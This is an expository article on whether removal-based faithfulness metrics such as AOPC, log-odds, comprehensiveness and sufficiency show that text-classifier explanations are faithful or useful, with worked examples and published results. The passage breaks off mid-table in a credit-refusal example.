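# Can AOPC and Log-Odds Scores Tell Us Whether an Explanation Is Useful to People?

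## What AOPC and log-odds compute and what they are used to claim

A text classifier gives a piece of writing a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, with so many adjustable numbers that nobody can tell from them why a particular review was labelled negative. One common way to explain a prediction is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel) for its contribution to that prediction. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlighting.

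Researchers use AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) and the log-odds score to tell good attributions from bad ones. For both, they remove the words that the explanation ranks highest, run the classifier again, and measure how far its confidence in the original label falls. A bigger fall counts in the explanation's favour.

### How attribution methods score words

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a snippet from a film review that its classifier labelled negative: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." An attribution for this text is a list of nine numbers, one per word. Most readers would expect a large number on "sucks". The word "not" carries no sentiment on its own, but it turns "heartwarming" into a complaint, so it ought to get much of the credit too.

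Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or word omission, deletes each word in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted label drops. It is easy to understand and needs one run of the model per word. Because it deletes only one word at a time, it can give low scores to two important words when either one is enough to support the prediction.

LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the review with random words removed, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weight for each word is that word's score.

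Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that word is added to a subset of the other words, averaged within each subset size and then across sizes. The average includes subsets that contain "heartwarming", so the value for "not" reflects its effect on that word. A text of $d$ words has $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each word, which is far too many to check, so KernelSHAP and SampleShapley sample them, while L-Shapley and C-Shapley consider only a word's neighbours.

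Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. It averages the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a neutral reference input, often all zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's real and reference values. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

These methods often give different answers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the differences to assumptions that users rarely see, such as how an "absent" word is represented to the model. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. For a neural network, there is usually no known correct ranking to compare these explanations against, so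 AOPC and related scores try to evaluate them without one.

### AOPC

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced AOPC for images. They wanted to grade heatmaps, which are attributions over pixels, without asking a person whether a heatmap looked right. Their procedure replaces the highest-ranked block of 9×9 pixels with random values, then the second-highest, and so on, and records the classifier's output after each step. Write $f(x^{(0)})$ for the output on the untouched image and $f(x^{(k)})$ for the output after $k$ replacements. Then

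$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all images. Samek and colleagues used 100 steps, enough to overwrite 15.7% of each image, and ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. If one plots the output against $k$, the curve falls, and AOPC is the average gap between the starting level and the curve. Higher is better.

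AOPC averages the fall in probability over steps, so an earlier fall gives a higher score. In an invented example, a review's probability starts at 0.90 and three words are removed one at a time. Under one ranking the probability falls to 0.40, 0.30 and then 0.20. Under another it falls to 0.80, 0.70 and then 0.20. The first ranking has an AOPC of 0.45 and the second 0.25, because the first puts the decisive word at the top.

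*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) adapts the measure to text. Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted label, and the top ten words are deleted one at a time. With a small neural network on film reviews, leave-one-out reached an AOPC of 0.244, against 0.008 for a random ranking. The same method with the same kind of network reached only 0.142 when the task was to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Nguyen tentatively suggests that sentiment can depend on a few strong words, whereas the evidence for a topic tends to be spread over many. An AOPC of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the model.

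### The log-odds score

The log-odds metric also began with images. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) tested attribution methods by erasing pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit, then erased up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image) with the largest positive differences. They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two digits, $\log(p_{\text{original}}/p_{\text{target}})$.

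The version of the log-odds score adapted for text drops the target class. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 test documents from each of three datasets, replaced the highest-ranked words with zero padding, and tracked the average log-odds score of the predicted label as the share of masked words grew. Padding is filler that programs add to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length.

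Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, write the score out as a formula:

$$\text{log-odds score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\log\frac{q_1}{p_1} + \log\frac{q_2}{p_2} + \dots + \log\frac{q_N}{p_N}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for its predicted label on the $i$-th of $N$ texts, and $q_i$ is its probability for the same label after padding replaces a chosen share of the top-ranked words. When confidence falls, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ is below one and its logarithm is negative, so lower scores are better. The paper's own attribution method, HEDGE, repeatedly splits a text where the two sides interact least and scores the pieces.

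### Keeping the evidence as well as removing it

A third family of scores adds the reverse test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. They call such a passage a rationale, and they grade a model's chosen rationale $r$ with two numbers. If $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for its predicted label $j$,

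$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, and should be high. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when only the rationale is kept, and should be low.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about the same explanation. For example, a review might contain both "awful" and "dreadful", and a classifier might give "negative" a probability of 95% whenever either word is present. An explanation that highlights only "awful" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone keeps the probability at 95%. But it has the worst plausible comprehensiveness, because removing "awful" leaves "dreadful" in place and the probability doesn't change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček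 and Biega, 2026) shows that, for some models and inputs, the two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The terms have since come to overlap. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) treats comprehensiveness and sufficiency as two variants of AOPC. Both remove every feature in turn and average the change in the model's output over all steps, but comprehensiveness starts from the top of the ranking and sufficiency from the bottom.

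Work on images more often uses the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) proposed in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in ranked order, starting with the highest, and measures the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. If deletion and AOPC use the same $N$ steps and the same replacement, AOPC in Edin and colleagues' version equals $f(x)$ minus the deletion area, so the two scores rank explanations identically for any one image. This relation doesn't hold for insertion, because the model is run on a different series of images.

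### Two names that do not fit their formulas

The HEDGE paper reports both AOPC and log-odds, and in each case the formula and the name disagree. Its AOPC is

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - d_i)$$

where $p_i$ is again the probability of the predicted label on the full text, and $d_i$ is its probability on the text without the top $k$% of words. The sum runs over texts. Nothing sums over removal steps, so at the paper's main setting of $k = 20$ the result is the drop at one cut-off, with no curve and no area. In the vocabulary of ERASER it is plain comprehensiveness, with the top fifth of the words as the rationale. The two invented rankings that scored 0.45 and 0.25 above would tie at 0.70 if the cut-off came after the third word.

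The log-odds score uses the logarithm of one probability divided by another, not the odds its name suggests. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. When a probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the log ratio is −1.10, whereas the log-odds change by −3.04.

The two metrics also use different inputs. For AOPC, Chen and colleagues delete the top words and close the gap. For log-odds, they replace those words with padding, and a classifier may react to the padding itself. The two columns of scores therefore differ in both the arithmetic and the text the model received, though they look like two measurements of one experiment.

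The difference in how AOPC and log-odds are calculated can be enough to reverse which attribution method scores better. Suppose two methods each explain the same two reviews, and the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on both before any words are removed.

| | First review | Second review | Mean drop (HEDGE's AOPC) | Mean log ratio (HEDGE's log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
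| Method A | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.445 | −2.25 |
| Method B | 0.90 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.10 |

Method B scores better on AOPC, and method A scores better on the log ratio. A drop in probability can't exceed the starting probability, so one review can add at most 0.90 to the total. The log ratio has no such limit. Going from 0.30 to 0.01 adds only 0.29 to the drop in probability but 3.4 to the log ratio, enough to make up for a second review on which method A achieved nothing. So AOPC favours a method that does fairly well on every text, while the log ratio can favour one that does extremely well on a few. Neither preference has much to do with what the classifier relied on, and the example contains no information about that.

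True log-odds would give a third set of results, and they can rank the methods differently from the log ratio that is called log-odds. With the numbers in the table, they also favour A, though narrowly (−3.40 against −3.04). If the probability for method A's collapsed review were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the log ratio would still favour A by a wide margin (−1.70 against −1.10), but true log-odds would favour B (−2.84 against −3.04).

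Reversals of this kind turn up in real results. HEDGE's authors tested seven attribution methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, with sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard collection of film-review sentences. They removed or padded the top 20% of words:

| Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Log-odds (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 |
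| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 |
| SampleShapley | 0.462 | −0.836 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | −0.809 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | −0.765 |
| C-Shapley | 0.410 | −0.754 |
| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 |

Leave-one-out beats KernelSHAP on AOPC, 0.464 to 0.411, but loses to it on log-odds, −0.723 to −0.765. Among all the methods listed, leave-one-out ranks second on AOPC and sixth on log-odds. On the longer IMDB film reviews, the pair reverses by wider margins, with leave-one-out ahead on AOPC, 0.335 to 0.223, and behind on log-odds, −0.849 to −0.917. The two metrics do agree for an LSTM, an older type of network, where they rank all eight methods that the paper tested on SST in the same order. The BERT columns differ in both the formula and the treatment of the removed words, so we cannot tell from the table which difference caused the reversal.

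Chen and colleagues did not comment on it, but they noticed that leave-one-out could beat HEDGE when they removed only a few words. They suspected that this was because its way of picking words matches how the metrics are calculated. They also concluded from the scores in the LIME row that LIME is "not fully capable of interpreting" a deep model like BERT. They may be right, but this conclusion already goes from a score to a judgement about the quality of an explanation.

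### Faithful, plausible, useful

People may call an explanation good for three different reasons. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a person, whether or not it is true of the model. It is *useful* to the degree that it improves a person's performance at a stated task, such as predicting the model's output or catching its mistakes.

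Faithfulness and plausibility diverge when a model reasons badly. If a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are usually negative, a faithful explanation will highlight the director's name, which will look absurd to a reader. An explanation that highlights "sucks" instead will look sensible but misdescribe the model. DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark therefore measures the two properties separately, using agreement with human markings for plausibility, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency for faithfulness. Samek and colleagues similarly note that an image heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the picture. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that an odd explanation may be a correct description of a flawed model or a flawed description of a sound one, and a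 person can't tell which by studying the highlighting.

Usefulness depends on both the explanation and the task. Nguyen gives the example of a review that calls Steve Martin "one of the funniest men alive" and then pans the film. The classifier labelled it positive, and the explanation highlighted words such as "funniest" and "hilarious". A developer can see that the model mistook praise for the actor for praise for the film. Someone deciding whether to see the film gains nothing from the highlighting and might be misled by it. The explanation is equally faithful in both cases. A removal metric (any score computed from the model's response to deleting, masking or replacing features) involves no person and no task, so it cannot measure usefulness directly. The HEDGE paper reports a separate test of usefulness, in which annotators guessed the model's prediction from the explanation.

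Anyone who takes a high AOPC as a reason to show an explanation to people is therefore relying on two inferences:

1. A good score shows that the explanation is faithful to the model.
2. A faithful explanation helps the person who receives it.

Experiments on models can test whether the scores show which words a model relies on, but only experiments with people can test whether they show that an explanation is useful. Scores could also correlate with usefulness for some other reason, for instance because the words that most affect a sentiment classifier are the ones any reader would pick. A high score might then predict a helpful explanation on film reviews but not on a task where the model's evidence is less obvious.

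Researchers have disagreed from the start about how well such scores measure faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues made the strongest claim. They argued that comparison with human annotations cannot show whether an explanation is the "true cause" of a decision, and proposed deletion and insertion as "causal metrics" that could. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and presented their two scores as a starting point. Nguyen described word-deletion scores as a "simplistic proxy" for the quality of an explanation.

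Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is too loose a requirement to pick out one formula, so two metrics can disagree without either being measured incorrectly. The metrics differ in which changed inputs they compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. In the two-review example, anyone who prefers the average drop to the average log ratio therefore has to give a reason based on the explanation's purpose. The paper's case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the refusal. The argument seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that papers reporting AOPC or log-odds seldom give such a reason.

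### Current practice

Despite this, the use of removal metrics has not slowed. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic scores for explanations, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. These scores include removal metrics, and two papers from 2026 show how researchers now use them.

In image research, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps by optimising deletion and insertion directly. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels by importance, and sorting gives no gradient to learn from, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can be partly in the top $k$. The resulting heatmaps follow the outlines of objects more closely than those of rival methods. Training on these metrics also makes the first inference matter more, because the network will learn whatever improves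 its deletion and insertion scores, including anything that does not make the heatmaps more faithful.

The text example is *DMDINTEL* by Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), who fine-tuned three open language models of three to seven billion parameters as classifiers. They ranked words by how strongly each one moves the model's internal state along its dominant patterns. Most of their evaluation measures agreement with word rankings from another language model, GPT-4.1, and they label those rankings ground truth. This agreement is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because GPT-4.1 ranked the words by their importance to the label without seeing what the three classifiers did. To test faithfulness, they blank out the top-ranked words and record the drop in accuracy and confidence, on the view that "higher drops indicate more faithful attributions."

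Joshi and colleagues' results cast doubt on that reading. They write that their method comes first or second throughout, but on hate speech it has the smallest drops of the three methods for two of the three models. With the Llama model, for example, confidence falls by 0.32 under their ranking, 0.34 under integrated gradients and 0.37 under principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique used as a baseline. They explain the large accuracy drops under integrated gradients by saying that it concentrates on a narrow set of toxic keywords and misses other words that are essential in context. If that is correct, a less complete explanation produced the larger drop, and the size of the drop was a poor guide to which explanation was more faithful.

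## Arguments about what a drop in confidence can show

The hate-speech result is one reason to distrust a large drop in confidence, and researchers have given several others. The case for removal metrics is strong, and most of these researchers accept part of it.

### The case for removing words

A removal metric measures how the classifier's output changes when words are deleted. If deleting "sucks" from a review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, the model's output for that review depended on the word, whatever a reader thinks of it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write that for a given trained model there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". They argue that the drop can still be misleading as an explanation, because the altered texts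 are often unlike anything in the training data.

The alternatives also have problems. The obvious one, comparing explanations with passages that people have marked as important, can mislead because a model need not reason as people do. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first of three "logic traps", or faulty inferences, in the usual ways of evaluating attributions. Ju and colleagues demonstrated it by removing part of the input and observing the output. They trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, then blanked out every question while leaving the passage and the answer options. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the examples, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Any person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model would often have to leave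 it out.

Another alternative is to test for stability, which means checking whether a method gives similar explanations for two texts that have the same meaning and get the same label. This test can mislead because the model may have reached the same label in different ways. Ju and colleagues built a two-stage classifier in which the first stage picks some words and the second receives only those, so they knew exactly which words each prediction used. When they replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, 31.8% of the SST sentences had a version that kept its label although the model picked none of the same words. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. In these cases, a method that gave the same explanation for the original and the changed version would have been wrong about at least one of them.

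Removal metrics need neither human markings nor an assumption about similar texts, and they require little computation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from language models affects their explanations, uses two of these metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It justifies the choice by citing a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues, in which both metrics favoured more faithful explanations and required little computation.

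The test is exactly right for linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature's weight by its value and adds up the products $w_j x_j$, so setting feature $j$ to zero lowers the output by $w_j x_j$ regardless of which other features are missing. Removing features in order of these products, largest first, therefore lowers the output as fast as possible. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that ranking by the weights alone may not. Suppose one feature has weight 5 and value 0.1, and another has weight 2 and value 1. Removing the first lowers the output by only 0.5, while removing the second lowers it by 2. The weights correctly describe how sensitive the output is to each feature, but they do worse on the test because it measures contribution. Wang and Wang therefore argue that a metric can fairly evaluate only explanations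 that are meant to measure the same thing.

### When either word is enough

Language is full of redundancy, such as "awful" and "dreadful" in the earlier example, and a linear model cannot represent it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives another example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful".

In an invented example, a review contains the words "great", "superb" and "fun". Either "great" or "superb" alone gives the classifier most of its confidence in "positive", and "fun" adds a little on its own.

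| Words removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.90 | 0 |
| "great" (or "superb") | 0.90 | 0 |
| "fun" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "fun" and "great" (or "superb") | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| all three | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Leave-one-out gives "great" and "superb" zero and "fun" 0.05, so the least important word appears to be the only one that matters. The Shapley values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. Comprehensiveness with a cut-off of one word also ranks "fun" highest, because removing it produces the only drop. With a cut-off of two words, "great" and "superb" score much higher than any other pair. AOPC over all the steps is 0.2125 for the ranking "great, superb, fun" and 0.1375 for "fun, great, superb". Removing words cumulatively therefore deals with this redundancy if it goes far enough. But no single ranking is best at every cut-off, because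 the best word to remove first is not in the best pair.

Wang and Wang go further, saying that removal tests assume features act independently, which is true only of additive models. This seems too strong, because the drop after removing a pair of words measures the effect of removing that pair, even if the words interact. Independence matters when someone uses the effects of removing sets of words to give each word its own score.

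Hase and colleagues discuss a harder case from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model reads a string of digits and reports whether it contains more 8s than 1s. If the string has five 8s and three 1s, keeping only one 8 still gives the answer "more 8s", so that single digit gets a perfect sufficiency score. Yet De Cao and colleagues had evidence that their trained model counted all the 8s and 1s before deciding. This explanation would score poorly on comprehensiveness, since deleting one 8 leaves four against three and the answer stays the same. But at a cut-off of three digits, any three of the 8s would score best on comprehensiveness, even though that explanation omits the 1s the model also counted.

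De Cao and colleagues used the example to argue against searching for explanations that preserve the output. Hase and colleagues reply that if the best solution to an optimisation problem looks wrong, the objective is at fault, not the search. They add that nobody in this dispute has formalised what it means for a model to "use" a feature. This is a fair defence of searching, but it concedes the objection to sufficiency, because it allows an explanation to score perfectly while omitting most of what the model processed.

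### Optimising the score directly

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the explanation with the highest score instead of inventing an attribution method and hoping that it scores well. Zhou and Shah say that an explanation *solves* a metric for an input when no other explanation scores higher, and they show that researchers had already been using solved metrics without remarking on it.

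Leave-one-out gets the best possible score on two of these measures. The first is the rank correlation between an explanation's scores and the drops in confidence from deleting each word alone. Leave-one-out scores are those drops, so the correlation is 1 by definition. The second is whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. With two labels, deleting the word that causes the biggest drop will change the label if deleting any single word can. With three or more, this isn't guaranteed, because a smaller drop can change the label if all the lost probability goes to one other label. Sarpong and Commey note a similar case: some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and methods that guarantee this, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically.

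Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve. Zhou and Shah average both over every step from the full text to the empty one, and look for the ranking with the greatest difference between them (comprehensiveness minus sufficiency). The average sentence in their data has 19 words, which allows about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ rankings. But each score is a sum over steps, and the term for step $l$ depends only on which words make up the top $l$. So a program can build the ranking from the top down and keep a running total. This is a beam search:

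1. Try each word in first place. Run the model without that word and with only that word, and add up the results.
2. Keep the $B$ partial rankings with the best totals.
3. Extend each of them with every word it does not yet contain, add the new terms, and again keep the best $B$.
4. When every word has a place, return the best ranking.

A final step adds the same constant to every score so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction get negative scores.

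In the three-word review, raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improves the result when the target is comprehensiveness alone. With $B = 1$, the search puts "fun" first, because no other word has an immediate effect, and ends with 0.1375. With $B = 2$, the search also keeps "great" (or "superb", which ties with it). Removing the other of those two at the next step brings a drop of 0.40, so the search ends with the optimum of 0.2125.

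Zhou and Shah ran the search with $B = 100$ on a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using SST sentences:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
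| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME. Even with $B = 1$, it reached 0.717 in under half a second. Leave-one-out scores lower on comprehensiveness, as one would expect if many sentences contain redundant words. A random ranking gets 0.218, and LIME's score is 89% of the way from there to the score of the best ranking the search found.

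Rankings found by searching for high scores may be subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. They tested the searched rankings on a metric the search had not targeted, the share of words that must be deleted before the label flips. The searched rankings needed 25.2%, less than any other method. Zhou and Shah also shuffled the rankings with random noise, reasoning that the scores of a ranking that exploited quirks of particular word combinations would drop quickly. The searched rankings' scores worsened slightly faster than others on two metrics but remained better on both.

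One metric adds words back from least to most important and checks that confidence rises steadily. The random ranking scored best on it. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank last, so a good ranking adds them first, and they lower confidence before the supporting words raise it. A random order does not produce this dip. Researchers had been using the metric to grade explanations, but Zhou and Shah concluded that it was flawed, and they are surely right.

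Most of these checks rely on the same principle they are meant to test, because they also remove or restore words and watch the output. Zhou and Shah ran a more independent check using planted evidence. They randomised the labels, inserted words or sentences that gave away the new label, and retrained the model so that it had to rely on the insertions. The search, LIME and leave-one-out all found single inserted words every time. When whole sentences were inserted into texts of both classes, 67% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, compared with 72% for LIME. When only one class received insertions, the search did better than LIME, 92% to 84%. In that design, deleting the inserted sentence turns a text into an ordinary example of the other class, which is the kind of change the search looks for. On this check, the searched explanation is respectable but has no general lead over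 LIME.

Zhou and Shah recommend searching directly for explanations that score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They argue that if these two metrics are the measures of quality, there is no reason to use any other method. That is correct, but a critic can use the same reasoning to argue that anyone reluctant to replace LIME with such a search doubts that the metrics measure quality.

Hase and colleagues had compared searches with attribution methods a year earlier, on BERT models. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, so that none had the advantage of more computation. Their simplest method, random search, draws random sets of words, scores each one and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, though LIME won seven of ten on comprehensiveness. Only Parallel Local Search beat random search consistently. It starts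 from ten random sets, repeatedly swaps one chosen word for another, and keeps a swap only if the score improves. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, its comprehensiveness was 72.8 percentage points, against 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. On SST sentences short enough to check every possible set, it scored 56.28, and the best possible score was 56.29.

The comparison between random search and LIME mostly measures the advantage of using the metric to choose an explanation. Random search computes the metric about a thousand times before returning an explanation, whereas LIME never uses it. The result therefore does not show that LIME's explanations contain less information about a model than random guesses do.

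On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials, Parallel Local Search reached a sufficiency score of −20.8 points, so the words it chose made the model about 21 points more confident than the full text did. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* treats a negative score as support for the claim that the words are sufficient, and in a narrow sense it is. But such a selection leaves out the evidence that lowered the model's confidence, and it still scores better than one that reproduces the model's confidence on the full text.

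In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce heatmaps for images that optimise the insertion and deletion curves. They believe nobody had optimised these curves directly before, although Hase and colleagues and Zhou and Shah had done the equivalent for text. Their score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Over four image classifiers, their method, Ra-NEM, averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. On VGG16, an older network, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts each heatmap in one pass instead of optimising it for the individual image.

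Ra-NEM's heatmaps also stayed stable under small amounts of input noise and changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the optimisation did not produce nonsense. The theory behind it is less secure, because Møller and colleagues' proof that one ranking can be best at every cut-off assumes that the best $n$ features always lie within the best $n+1$. They concede that this is arguably unrealistic for many models, and the example of "great", "superb" and "fun" violates the assumption for deletion with only three features.

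### Is the metric another attribution method?

The remaining trap that Ju and colleagues describe concerns removal metrics. If AOPC deletes a single word, its value is that word's leave-one-out score. They argue that a high AOPC therefore shows that an explanation resembles the output of leave-one-out, which is itself an attribution method that nobody has shown to be faithful. They predicted that the method most similar to a removal metric would score highest on it.

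They tried this with a BERT sentiment classifier and three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg averages over the words that BERT considers plausible in its place. HEDGE scores a phrase by padding out the rest of the sentence. All three tests below are variants of AOPC in which higher is better:

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the top 20% of words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
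| Replaces the top 20% with words BERT suggests | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads the *unimportant* words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method ranks first on the test that works the same way it does. HEDGE ranks last in the first row, which is the test used in HEDGE's own paper.

The first two rows differ only in the replacement, and that is enough to change the winner. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise finds that, for images, rankings on deletion and insertion depend heavily on the replacement. The experiment's third row also changes which words are removed, so it is closer to sufficiency than to ordinary AOPC. HEDGE came last in both tests that removed the top words. A researcher who can choose the test can therefore choose the winner, but in this experiment changing the replacement alone was not always enough.

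The reduction to leave-one-out is also exact only when the metric removes a single word. When a metric removes words cumulatively through the whole text, leave-one-out can score badly, as it did in Zhou and Shah's experiment. A method's resemblance to the metric is not a fault in itself. If the claim is that deleting a certain word lowers the model's confidence, a method that deletes the word and records the result is accurate. It is a mistake, though, to treat that accuracy as knowledge of how the model reasoned.

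Wang and Wang found that even a random explanation can score well on this test when the inputs are images. They masked pixels in images given to the classifier VGG-16, following the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method. At first, random masking lowered the classifier's score faster than Grad-CAM's order did. Grad-CAM selects connected patches, while random masking scatters dots over the whole picture. When Wang and Wang scattered the dots only within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest, the score fell faster than with either of the first two methods. Both the choice of region and the scattering contributed to the drop, and the metric combines them in one number.

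Zhou and Shah accept that metrics and attribution methods are interchangeable, and call this the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines the best explanation as the one that scores best on it. Any attribution method can also be turned into a metric. If $d(x)$ is the method's explanation of input $x$, one can grade another explanation $e$ by its closeness to $d(x)$, measured as $-\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$. LIME would get a perfect score on the LIME metric, but nobody would publish that result because it is obviously circular. Grading a deletion-based method by deletion is also circular, and the circularity is only slightly less obvious.

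The justification for a metric therefore has to come from outside it. Zhou and Shah propose "demonstrable utility", which requires that an explanation make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. Ju and colleagues also want more attention to applications, as do Wang and Wang. Testing explanations on practical tasks would measure usefulness directly, without asking whether the explanations are faithful, although a developer looking for a spurious correlation still needs an explanation that is true of the model.

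### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues look for the outside justification in the purpose of the explanation. They write a faithfulness metric for an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,]$$

where $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ to make between the original input and altered ones, $\ell$ assesses the model's response in each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both assess a removal by the drop in the model's score, but comprehensiveness makes one comparison and AOPC averages over several. Sufficiency instead counts a high remaining score as a success. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight published criteria in this way.

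One of the eight, explanation infidelity, asks whether an attribution correctly predicts the size of each change in output. They show how far it can part company with the other two using an invented model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution that reports those four numbers, which is what leave-one-out would do, has zero infidelity when the test also changes one feature at a time. Its top two features, however, do worst on both of the other criteria:

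| Features named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 (leave-one-out) | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | **13** |
| 3 and 4 | **19** | 14 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that people who disagree about such a case usually share a general idea of faithfulness but have different claims in mind. Highlighting words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the highlighting itself does not show which is meant.

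Their case study is about how far a real use can settle the question. The official interpretation of the American rules requires the principal reasons in a credit-refusal notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default and those of an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares.

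The reference applicant has the same role here as the replacement rule has for text, but in lending there are good reasons to prefer a particular choice. One method suggested in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A refused applicant also learns more from a comparison with someone who barely qualified than with someone who has an excellent record. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

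The setting is less helpful when factors act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if this factor alone is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
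| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
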